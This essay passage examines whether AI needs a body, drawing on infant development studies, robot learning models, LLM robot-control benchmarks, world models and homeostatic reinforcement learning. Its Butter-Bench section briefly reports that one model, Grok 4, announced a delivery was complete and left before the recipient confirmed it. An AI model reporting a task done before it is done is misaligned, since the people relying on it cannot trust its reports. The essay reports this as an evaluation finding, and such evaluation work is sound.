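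Adolph's account explains the separate learning curves better, but it doesn't easily explain the cart experiment. The infants who drove the carts reacted to the deep side even though they couldn't crawl and driving had taught them nothing about their limbs' limits. In both accounts infants learn from moving themselves, but the accounts differ on how widely that learning applies. The difference matters for AI because knowledge of one body's limits is of little use to a system without that body.

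Infants who can crawl also tend to be better at finding hidden objects. In 1988 Rosanne Kermoian and Joseph Campos hid a toy in one spot and then, as infants watched, in another. Infants often look in the first spot again. After a three-second delay, 76% of infants with at least nine weeks' experience of crawling or using a walker searched correctly, compared with 13% of infants of the same age who couldn't move around. Infants who dragged themselves along on their bellies did no better than those who couldn't move around. The researchers suggested that belly crawling took so much effort that these infants had no attention left for their surroundings.

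In a later study, seven infants with spina bifida, a condition that delays crawling, showed a similar change. They found a hidden toy in 14% of trials before they could crawl and 64% afterwards. They started crawling at ages ranging from 8.5 to 13.5 months, so age alone is unlikely to explain the change. Still, none of these studies assigned infants to crawl, and Wood's chicks, which had no such practice, expected hidden objects to persist. Moving around may teach infants to keep track of a toy rather than teach them that it still exists.

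### Mittens that pick things up

Three-month-old infants can barely grasp anything. In 2002 Amy Needham and colleagues gave some of them mittens with Velcro palms and toys that stuck to the mittens when touched. After about two weeks of short daily sessions at home, these infants explored new toys more than infants without the practice. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville and colleagues found that a few minutes with the mittens affected how three-month-olds watched other people. After seeing someone repeatedly reach for one of two toys, infants who had already used the mittens looked longer when the person reached for the other toy, which suggests they had understood the earlier reaches as directed at a particular toy.

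Later findings are mixed. In a 2015 study by Joshua Williams and colleagues, infants who used sticky mittens were no better at reaching than infants who used ordinary ones. In 2019, Shari Liu and colleagues reported five experiments with 152 infants who were too young to reach for things and had no mitten training. These infants looked longer when somebody took a needlessly long path to an object, but only if the object changed as soon as the person touched it. So infants seem to know something about causes and goals before they can pick anything up, and practice may add to that.

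### Children who can hardly move

If learning requires moving, children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) type 1 should have serious difficulty learning. The disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Without treatment, these children never sit unaided, and many can't speak.

*Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) reports on 22 such children aged 3 to 11. They were tested on choosing the missing piece of a pattern. An examiner pointed to each option, and the child signalled yes or no, for instance by moving an eyebrow. Their median IQ was 120, compared with an average of 100, and it was the same in the more and less severe forms of the disease. The 13 who completed a grammar test had a median score at the 50th percentile for their age.

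These children may have been unusually able, because the clinic had seen 74 children with the disease and the study included only those in stable health who could reliably signal yes and no. An examiner who points to each option might also unintentionally give away the answer. Matching patterns doesn't test how well a child judges distances or predicts how objects will behave. But if movement were the main source of general reasoning, even a selected group should not do this well.

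*Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, reports less encouraging results from 32 children aged 18 to 30 months treated with modern drugs for SMA type 1. Fourteen scored below the normal range for thinking. Children with better hand skills tended to have higher thinking scores (rank correlation 0.65), but the scores were not significantly related to overall motor function. This fits the idea that handling objects teaches children to think, but Biagi and colleagues warn that many items in such tests require movement, so a child with weak hands may know the answer and still lose the point.

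The disease itself may also affect thinking in some children. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two cases. There is little evidence overall. In *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, Polido, Miranda and colleagues (2019) found only nine suitable studies from three decades. *Executive function is inversely correlated with physical function* reports that weaker adults did better on tests of executive function, which includes planning and self-control, whereas the body claim predicts that they would do worse.

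Most of these children can still choose where to look, and a parent who follows their gaze may fetch what they want. The children can then learn what their signals achieve, even though other people do the moving. This fits the social-needs claim fairly well, but none of these studies compared children who had responsive caregivers with children who didn't.

Some theorists think that people understand a movement they see by unconsciously simulating it with the part of the brain they would use to make it. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016). In eight experiments, people born with missing or severely shortened arms recognised, predicted and remembered arm and hand actions as well as other people did. In a later study, such people were less accurate with hand actions than with leg actions when the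 display was degraded, but not when it was intact. Experience with one's own hands may therefore help when the view is poor. However, these people had used other parts of their bodies all their lives, so the results show only that understanding actions doesn't require a particular limb.

### Learning words through one child's camera

Even a model without a body can learn from a child's experience. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy called Sam wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life in that period. The model learned to match each image with the words people said at the time and to separate it from words they said at other times.

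In the test, the model was given the name of an object and had to pick it out from four pictures. It was right 62% of the time across 22 kinds of object, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet scored 67%. The first model's score fell to 35% on pictures of objects against plain backgrounds, which looked unlike Sam's home.

So a passive learner can connect some words to things from a modest amount of one child's experience. The result covers only a few dozen nouns, though, and is little evidence about learning causes or plans. Sam's own actions also shaped that experience. He turned towards things and picked them up, and his parents named what he was looking at.

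In the Santa Fe Institute's *Nature of Intelligence, Ep. 4*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank says that models improve less than one might hope as they get more video from children's homes. The video may show the same toy truck for hours and only one dog. A model trained on it doesn't recognise other dogs, whereas children do after seeing one or two. Frank doesn't know what explains the difference, but suggests it could be a body, other people or built-in concepts.

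In the same programme, the psychologist Linda Smith describes training networks on 400 million images from cameras worn by babies. Networks trained on the images in order, from birth to 12 months, later learned the names of objects and actions better than those trained on them in reverse or shuffled order. The order comes partly from babies' bodies, since what they see changes as they learn to sit, reach and crawl, but the networks benefited from it without having bodies.

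Smith also stresses that what a baby does next depends on what it already knows, so it keeps producing data that suits its stage of learning. Sam's video suited Sam's stage of learning, but not necessarily a model's. A model that selected its own next image might learn more from the same number of hours, and it could find those images through a search engine.

### Body, control and feedback

These experiments mix three things that a learner can have separately: a physical body, control over what it perceives next, and feedback on what its actions changed. A visitor who looks around a museum controls what they see but changes nothing. Someone who throws darts blindfolded while a friend calls out the score gets feedback but has almost no control over what they perceive.

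| Learner | Body | Control over input | Feedback on actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried kitten | Yes | Head and eyes only | Little | Didn't avoid the deep side |
| Kitten watching toy cars | Yes | Head and eyes only | Little | Told deep from shallow |
| Infant driving a cart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Became warier of heights |
| Child with SMA type 1 | Yes, with little movement | Mostly through the eyes | Mostly through other people | High reasoning scores in one study, mixed in another |
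| Model trained on Sam's video | No | No | No | Learned some names of objects |
| Digital agent | No | Yes, in software | Yes, in software | Matches professionals on some desk work |

The experiments in the table can't show that a body is necessary for learning, however well they replicate, because every animal and child in them had one. The experiments changed how much the learners could control, how much feedback they got and often how much attention they paid.

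Researchers can use software to test the effects of control and feedback without a body. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Georg Ostrovski and colleagues at DeepMind adapted Held and Hein's design for pairs of neural networks. One network played Atari video games and learned from the results. The other learned from the same screens, moves and scores but never chose a move, and it usually played far worse when tested. Boredom can't explain the difference, and neither network had a body. The passive network probably did worse because a learner that never acts doesn't discover its own mistakes, which is also why copied driving goes wrong.

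Like the passive network, a language model in its first stage of training has neither control nor feedback. Reinforcement learning on programming tasks adds both. The agent decides which file to open, changes a line, runs the program and sees whether the error has gone. It can also learn about causes in software by changing one thing and leaving the rest alone, as the baby does with the light switch. It still has control and feedback after training ends.

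The café agent's contact with physical things is much poorer. It depended on baristas to mention that the tomatoes had gone soft. A camera in the fridge would have given it much better feedback, and a camera it could point would also have given it some control.

Moving with a body seems to be the usual way to learn what that body can do. A robot, unlike a digital agent, needs to learn whether it can climb down from a bed. If Adolph is right about infants, a robot that changes from wheels to legs may have to learn about edges again.

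## Robots and physical work

The most direct form of the body claim is that acting on the physical world requires a body that senses and moves. Nobody disputes this for lifting a cup, but the body doesn't have to belong to whatever makes the decisions. The Stockholm café agent relies on its baristas to do the physical work, and a surgeon can operate through a robot in another room. It is less clear how much a system must have learned through a body before it can direct one well. Robots are useful for studying this because engineers can run different software on the same robot or have a person control it.

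### Why chess came before walking

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to make animals very good at perceiving and moving, so people don't notice how hard it is. Abstract reasoning, he argued, evolved recently and feels hard because people aren't especially good at it.

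Rodney Brooks, then at MIT, built robots from layers of simple behaviours. The bottom layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer linked sensors to motors without a central model of the world, whereas many robots of the time built a symbolic description of their surroundings and planned with it before moving. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990) and "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Brooks argued that AI should start with simple but complete creatures that cope with the real world, then add abilities step by step, as evolution had. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) credits this period with the lasting principle that an agent's body and actions help determine what it can perceive and learn.

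Language models learned to write sonnets without first learning to walk. In *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, written a year after ChatGPT came out, Brooks recalls arguing that human language depends so much on other experience that a program without that experience could not use language consistently well. He now calls such arguments "challenged or broken", though he still doubts that ChatGPT understands anything as people do. Other roboticists have conceded less. Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) compares language models to sophisticated calculators for words and rejects Alan Turing's idea that conversation by text is a sufficient test of intelligence.

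Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl argue in *Position* (2024) that embodied AI is a necessary step towards general intelligence. Like Tan and Jaiswal, they don't think embodiment requires a robot. They count even a network router that adapts to traffic as embodied.

Moravec's observation has aged better than Brooks's programme. As of February 2026, no general-purpose robot had made a plate of pasta.

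### From captions to movements

Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, recounts that in 2022 Google researchers used a language model to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps like "obtain a rag". Separate software had to produce the movements, which turned out to be the harder part. The next year, the researchers took a model that could already handle text and images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its largest version could issue only one to three commands a second.

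A recent model from the company Physical Intelligence, which Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe, is built in roughly these stages:

1. The developers start with a model from Google that has four billion parameters and has already learned from text and images. It can recognise a dishwasher before it has controlled a robot.
2. They collect recordings of robots at work, many of them under human control. Each recording pairs camera images and joint positions with the movements that followed. They add videos that people filmed from their own point of view, and more text and images from the web.
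3. They train the model to predict the recorded movements.
4. A smaller network attached to the model outputs the next 50 movement commands, about a second's worth on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then looks at the scene again.
5. Reinforcement learning improves performance on particular tasks. The company had used it to train specialist models for jobs such as making espresso, and the new model learns from recordings of those specialists.

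The training objective in the third step is approximately:

maximise E[log π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ | oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, C)]

The a's are movements, the o's are recent images and joint positions, and C is the prompt. This is next-token prediction with movements in place of words, so such a robot learns mostly by imitation.

The model gets some information about results through its prompt. The recordings include clumsy and failed attempts, and each has labels for its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. In use, the developers always prompt the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. The recordings also show people stepping in to correct a robot, which provides some of the guidance that the expert gives in DAgger.

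The general model matched the reinforcement-learning specialists at their own tasks and completed more laundry and box-folding jobs per hour. When Ai and colleagues left recordings of the robots' own test runs out of the training data, performance fell, especially the number of successes per hour. So a model trained to copy can benefit from other systems' trial and error without receiving a reward itself.

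### Thirty unfamiliar homes

A robot that has made one bed a thousand times may fail at another because it is lower or closer to the wall. *π0.5* (2025) was trained partly to cope with new settings and objects, which its developer, Physical Intelligence, had described as the biggest challenge in robotics when it released an earlier model.

In September 2026 the humanoid robot company Figure ran the most demanding test of this so far. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robot to work there without any new training. The jobs included folding towels, making beds and picking things up. *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A version with the same hardware and task data, but without pretraining on Figure's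 large collection of data on everyday physical activity, succeeded in 9%.

Figure gave no human baseline, but most adults could fold a stranger's towels nearly every time. A 56% success rate is also well below what a household would accept. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) suggest that there would be a large consumer market for robots that could do laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability. The table shows some of the results Rivière and Denain had collected by February 2026.

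| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | New objects or places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking items in warehouses | Over 99% | Close to human | Thousands of objects, but fixed sites |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed | Some new sites |
| Sorting packages | About 95% | About 4 times slower | Not shown |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About 5 times slower for simple items | New items in a new home |
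| Folding harder items, such as jeans | 75% | At least 10 times slower for jeans | As above |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | About 5 times slower | Not shown |

Robots do best where the surroundings are fixed or mistakes are harmless. A delivery robot can be 10 centimetres off course unnoticed, but a gripper that misses a glass by that much has failed. This is why robots already deliver food in several cities, while the closest thing to a furniture-assembling robot only holds planks in place as a person drives all the screws. Rivière and Denain consider slowness a smaller problem, since a robot can fold laundry while its owner is out.

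### A match and numb fingertips

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks gives two reasons for doubting that humanoid robots will become skilful with their hands by copying videos. The first is that the videos leave out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a Swedish laboratory, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

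He adds that machine learning succeeded with speech partly because telephone engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a sound signal people need. Nobody has yet found a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

Brooks's second reason is that most robots learn the wrong thing, a rule that maps what their sensors detect now to what they should do now. People seem instead to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in this view, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for funding.

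The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, which suggests that touch makes handling faster and more reliable but isn't always essential. However, she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, and she had learned to strike matches before her fingertips were numbed. Robots have also done more without touch than Brooks's essay suggests they would. The model that Ai and colleagues describe receives only images and joint positions, and its robots have two-jawed grippers instead of hands, but they can still peel vegetables, slice a courgette and make an espresso. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson devised a set of everyday challenges, including using a key, all of which an eight-year-old could do. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on them.

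Brooks criticised Figure for relying on video, and the company has since moved closer to his view. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes new touch sensors in the robot's fingertips and cameras in its palms. If these additions help a great deal, part of the shortfall in physical work will have come from the body, though engineers can add the sense that was missing.

### Language models at the controls

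Putting a language model in charge of a robot, when it has never controlled one, tests how far learning without a body goes. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs, the company behind the café, gave six models a small wheeled robot with a camera, a map and a messaging account. They asked the models to deliver butter to a colleague, and also tested parts of the job separately, such as working out which package contained the butter. Each model attempted each of the six tasks five times.

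The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its attempts. Three people averaged 95% when they controlled the same robot from a web page, with the same tools and without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. The robot's body can't explain this gap, because the people and the models both used it. But the people had a lifetime of experience with their own bodies, and some of the models' mistakes seem to come from lacking it. The models plotted straight routes through walls. One drove the robot down some stairs, and the models avoided stairs only after the researchers told them the robot had wheels.

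Other mistakes had little to do with space. In one task, the colleague had moved from the spot marked on the map, and the robot had to notice and ask where they were. No model did this in any attempt. In another, the robot had to wait until the colleague confirmed that they had taken the butter. The models succeeded 10% of the time and people 67%. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and left for its charger six seconds later. A proponent of the social-needs claim would expect this from a system that has never had to keep anyone's goodwill, but a clearer instruction to wait might have prevented the mistake.

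These were models from 2025, and newer ones have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how eight Anthropic employees without much robotics experience tried to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball in August 2025. One team of four could use Claude and the other could not. On the four programming tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Claude could not yet do the job alone, because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

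Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 could do the same four tasks in under ten minutes without human help. They attribute this to general progress in the models, since Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve their robotics. But Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards home, but couldn't correct its course with any precision. The employees could do this with a handheld controller after some practice. But they failed when they had to write a program for it, as Claude had to, and only a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded. So comparing Claude with the employees who used the controller is partly comparing programming with steering, which is easier.

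Williams reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, specifies the exact positions a robot's gripper should move to, whereas earlier language models left this to a specialised system. It briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for robots. Using a cheap robot arm and some brushes, it painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge on its fifth attempt. However, it pauses for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, which is fine for painting but too slow for handling a rolling ball.

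In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. When Astra worked from camera images and controlled the movements itself, it picked the right object 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software. On an easier test, where it chose among ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time. This fits Harnad's view that words need a link to the senses to have meaning, though a camera was enough to provide that link.

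*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu et al., 2026) reports more success with ready-made skills. The system gives Astra a humanoid robot, a memory of places it has seen, and skills such as walking somewhere, picking something up and opening a drawer. After each skill, the model sees the outcome and can change its plan. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot threw away spoiled cartons and, when somebody asked for their medicine, remembered where it had seen the medicine. These two demonstrations show that the approach can work, but not how often.

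OpenAI may have included robot recordings in Astra's training data, so people outside the company can't tell how much it learned from text and ordinary images. But general-purpose models went from driving down stairs to controlling robot arms in about a year, which is evidence against the view that a system has to develop in a body before it can use one.

### Body, data or objective

Robots fall short of people at physical work even though they have bodies, so having a body is clearly not enough. Their bodies could still be too poor, and the best way to check is to compare them with people controlling the same machines. Ai and colleagues had their model fold a T-shirt with a pair of long, heavy arms that had never been used for laundry. It did as well as expert operators on their first attempts with those arms. The operators' lifetime of folding gave them no advantage over the model on that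 job, and the arms probably held both back. In Butter-Bench, by contrast, people did far better than the models with the same robot, so the models' shortfall there came from the software.

The amount of data had the largest measured effect. With more data, Figure's robot went from 9% to 56% on the same hardware and with the same task data. Figure's *Introducing Index* calls generalisation "a Data Problem" and describes an app that collects recordings of people's physical activity. The improvement of 47 percentage points is hard to dismiss, even though Figure has spent heavily on this collection and has a strong incentive to present data as the answer.

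Like the text that language models learn from, these recordings came from people with bodies. Physical Intelligence also found that its models needed pretraining on robot data before they could make good use of human recordings. Without it, a model represented human and robot movements as unrelated. With more varied robot data, the two representations overlapped more, and the model performed better on new tasks. A defender of the body claim could say that a learner must know its own body before it can learn from watching others, but the model got that knowledge from recordings too, including recordings of robots quite unlike the one it later controlled.

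*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* attributes more of the shortfall to how robots learn. It argues that models trained to produce movements drift further off course with each error and can't work out what went wrong, and that making them larger won't be enough to fix these problems. On its scale from 0 (remote control) to 5 (full autonomy anywhere), today's vision-language-action models are at level 3, where the robot can follow instructions with several steps but a person must be ready to help. The paper found no evidence of a robot that works unattended for long periods across a broad range of jobs.

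The model from Physical Intelligence receives a new view of the scene two or three times a second, so the survey exaggerates when it describes these models as acting without feedback. Figure's results suggest that more data still helps a lot. But learning from the outcomes of its actions clearly helps a model too, since leaving out the robots' own attempts made the model slower. An experiment that varied the data and the objective separately on one robot would show which matters more.

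Robots also offer a test of whether a body makes an agent better at pursuing goals, and so far there is little sign that it does. The robot follows step-by-step instructions, such as "open the fridge door", from a person or a second model. When developers want a robot to plan a whole job, they usually add a language model. A towel-folding robot cannot decide to leave the towels because the bath is overflowing, unless somebody has put that decision in its planner. This matches the social-needs claim's prediction for robots trained by imitation. Defenders of the body claim can still object that nearly all of these robots learned from recordings.

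### What robot data teaches besides movement

If bodily experience teaches general lessons about causes and planning, training on robot data should make a model better at other things. Within robotics, such training carries over from one task to another. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute study, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs, that compared models trained on a single task with a model trained first on many tasks and then on that one. The model with the broader training did at least as well on nearly every task.

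Butter-Bench provides a small test of whether training in physical reasoning carries over to other skills. One of the six models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, had extra training of this kind for use in robots. It succeeded in 27% of its attempts, compared with 40% for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was no better at finding its way. It never succeeded on the tasks that involved people, while 2.5 Pro completed the full delivery in 40% of its attempts and waited for confirmation in 20%.

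This is weak evidence that the training failed to help. The difference, 8 successes out of 30 against 12 out of 30, could easily be chance. Google hasn't said which Gemini model the robotics version is based on. Judging by its response times, that model is probably smaller than 2.5 Pro, so it may have been less capable before the robotics training. Delivering butter is also a physical task, so the result doesn't show whether a body teaches anything about work like running a business. To test that, researchers could train one copy of a model on robot recordings and another on an equal amount of ordinary video, then have both manage a café's orders. If the first copy ordered fewer unneeded gloves, that would support the claim that a body teaches more than physical skills in a way that towel-folding results can't.

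The influence of general ability on robot control is much easier to see than the reverse. Vision-language-action models start out as models of text and images, and Claude and Astra got better at controlling robots as they got better in general.

### Learned world models

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, a learned ability to predict what will happen next and how one's actions would change it. He often points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models are trained on, and that most of what people know about the physical world is never written down. In late 2025 he left Meta to found a company based on a different kind of training.

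His design, which he set out in the 2022 essay *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, works in three steps. The system first turns what it sees into a compact summary s that leaves out unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. It then learns to predict the next summary from the current one and an action a:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

Finally, the system predicts the results of different sequences of actions and picks the sequence with the lowest total predicted cost, C(s₁) + C(s₂) + …, where C is high for situations it should avoid. A robot with such a model wouldn't need a demonstration of every job, because it could predict that pushing a full glass by the rim will tip it over.

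The bet depends much more on seeing than on having a body. In 2025, LeCun's team at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model learned how things move from the video and what an arm's commands do from the robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories where it hadn't been trained, picking things up and putting them down elsewhere. In a related approach from Physical Intelligence, a separate image model, also trained on web images and video, generates a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the robot tries to bring that about.

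The experience doesn't have to come from a physical body either. Figure trained the software that balances its robot entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments, and the software then worked on real robots. Chai and Railton had cautioned that skills learned in simulation are hard to transfer. Balance did transfer, even though it depends heavily on the body, but their warning is still fair for handling cloth and food, whose behaviour is harder to simulate than a robot's own legs.

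A world model only predicts what will happen. In LeCun's design, a component called the cost is used to judge which outcomes are worth having. He proposes that designers permanently build in part of it, to play the role that pain and hunger play in animals.

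## Needs that come from having to stay alive

Pain and hunger matter to an animal because its body can fail, whereas a robot of LeCun's design might not be harmed by the outcomes it was built to avoid. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think AI systems aren't agents because of this difference. Their view combines the two explanations by holding that AI lacks needs and that needs come from having a body that must keep itself alive.

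### What a bacterium has and a language model lacks

The enactive tradition, to which Birhane and McGann also belong, starts from the fact that living things fall apart unless they keep rebuilding themselves. Working in this tradition, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set three conditions for being an agent:

1. Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so sets itself apart from its surroundings.
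2. Normativity: the system is precarious, meaning that it will break down unless it acts, so some things are good for it and others bad.
3. Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its actions, and uses them to manage its dealings with its surroundings.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane and the chemicals inside, so sugar is good for it and a poison that damages the membrane is bad. It also does the swimming itself. The last condition is needed for cases like that of a hospital patient, where a nurse's care serves the patient's needs but the nurse is the one who acts.

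Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and only partly meets the third. People keep the model running, and it is hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the stored parameters, the text in progress or the hardware, for example. Nothing happens to the model if it does badly, and its developers chose the loss function that shaped it. It mostly responds to prompts, although it does more to determine what happens next when it reads its own output and uses tools and notes. They prefer to call ChatGPT "a library-that-talks".

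Their claim that a model never realises its mistakes unless prompted is out of date, because coding agents now run a program, detect that it fails and fix it without being told. A harder problem is that meeting the conditions doesn't correspond to being competent. A bacterium meets all of them but can't plan a week ahead, and the café agent obtained its permits despite failing two. A lack of self-maintenance therefore can't explain by itself why an agent orders too many napkins, though it could explain why the agent has no goals beyond those that people give it.

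The conditions also don't strictly require a metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros think that a person's habits form a second self-sustaining system on top of the biological one. For example, someone who identifies as a philosopher works to write good papers, and stays a philosopher by doing so. A machine might therefore meet the conditions by sustaining habits instead of cells, though the habits they have in mind develop through sensing and moving.

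### Damasio on feeling

Every animal has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within limits it can survive, a process called homeostasis. According to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, emotions and feelings arise from this regulation. Hunger, for instance, makes food matter to an animal even if it knows nothing about calories.

Damasio's best-known evidence is a patient he calls Elliot in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. Elliot had lost part of his frontal lobes to a brain tumour and the surgery to remove it. He still did well on intelligence tests but felt little emotion, and he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. Damasio concluded that people need feelings to choose among options, even when they can describe every option well. Elliot's difficulty is a little like that of the research agents that had trouble picking out the important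 findings. But Elliot still had a body that got hungry, so at most his case shows that signals about the body have to reach the parts of the brain that make decisions. Brain damage also seldom removes only one ability, so his indecision may have had causes other than the loss of emotion.

In 2019 Damasio and Kingson Man proposed building robots with soft, vulnerable bodies that would have to look after themselves. Their proposal was conceptual. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) places it within homeostatic reinforcement learning, a method that turns a need into a reward a machine can learn from.

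### Turning a need into a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves open where rewards come from. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive them from the state of the body. Each internal condition has a set point, the level at which the body works best. The drive D is the distance between the current state H and the set point, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

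r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and the agent eats 20 units of food. If its energy is at 60, its drive is 40. Eating raises its energy to 80 and lowers its drive to 20, so the reward is 40 − 20 = +20. If its energy is at 95, the same food raises it to 115 and its drive goes from 5 to 15, so the reward is 5 − 15 = −10. A grader would give the food the same score both times.

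For several needs at once, Keramati and Gutkin use a more general distance:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the level of one need and hᵢ* is its set point. The example above has n = m = 1. If n is larger than m and both are above 1, food is more rewarding to a hungrier agent. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the distance from its set point, so 20 units of food give a reward of 1,200 at a level of 60 and 2,000 at a level of 40. Being very thirsty also makes food less rewarding.

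Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also stays as close as possible to its set points, provided that it values later rewards less than earlier ones. If each step into the future multiplies a reward by γ, the total over an unlimited future can be rearranged like this:

Σₜ γᵗrₜ = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗD(Hₜ₊₁)

The agent can't change D(H₀), its drive at the start, so it can raise the total only by keeping its later drives low. Without discounting, gains and losses along the way cancel out. An agent that goes straight from 60 to 100 earns 40, and so does one that first drops to 20, since −40 + 80 = 40. With γ = 0.9, the detour earns only −40 + 0.9 × 80 = 32. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future.

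The method also explains how an animal can learn to act before it needs anything. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Within eight days their temperature no longer dropped much. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents with a set point for temperature learned to do the same.

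In comments published by eLife, a reviewer of the paper pointed out that people often do things that are bad for their bodies, citing obesity and drug-taking as examples. The theory can accommodate some of this. The brain has to judge food by its taste before the body has digested it, so unusually tasty food can mislead the brain. Keramati and Gutkin later extended the theory to model cocaine addiction. These additions make the theory more realistic, but also easier to fit to almost any behaviour after the fact.

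### Machines that have to look after themselves

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal in this way. It lived in a walled area with ten red and ten blue balls of food, each colour supplying a different nutrient. Its levels of both nutrients fell steadily, and it died if either got too low or too high. At the usual rate, an animal that started at its set points and ate nothing would starve in about five and a half minutes. Each ball supplied enough of one nutrient to last about 33 seconds.

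The simulated animals learned to control their eight joints and forage. When the researchers gave them food with the wrong balance of nutrients, they compromised between eating too much of one nutrient and too little of the other, in patterns that biologists have measured in real animals. The pattern depended on the animals' metabolism, for example on whether a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other. But the researchers had programmed these metabolic rules to test whether they would produce the patterns. They also penalized the animals slightly for leaning over and for effort, so the animals did not learn from hunger alone.

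If this animal were simply rewarded for each ball, it could eat itself to death. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports an earlier study in which a simple reward for capturing food did not lead to self-regulation. A stronger alternative to the homeostatic reward is a penalty at every step for the agent's distance from the set points, but the rearranged sum shows that this amounts to the same objective. The form of the reward still affects how easily an agent learns. Yoshida et al. (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several definitions and found that rewarding the change in drive worked best.

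Having several needs seems to help agents do more than find food. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study that gave each of an agent's needs its own learner and let the learners compete over what to do next. The agent then coped better with complex, changing surroundings. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated agents with several needs stocked up when resources were sparse. This is only weak evidence against Schmied's guess that needs without social learning don't lead to general planning, because squirrels also stock up, presumably without general planning. In the simplest of these simulated environments, the researchers also calculated the best behaviour directly, so no agent had to learn it.

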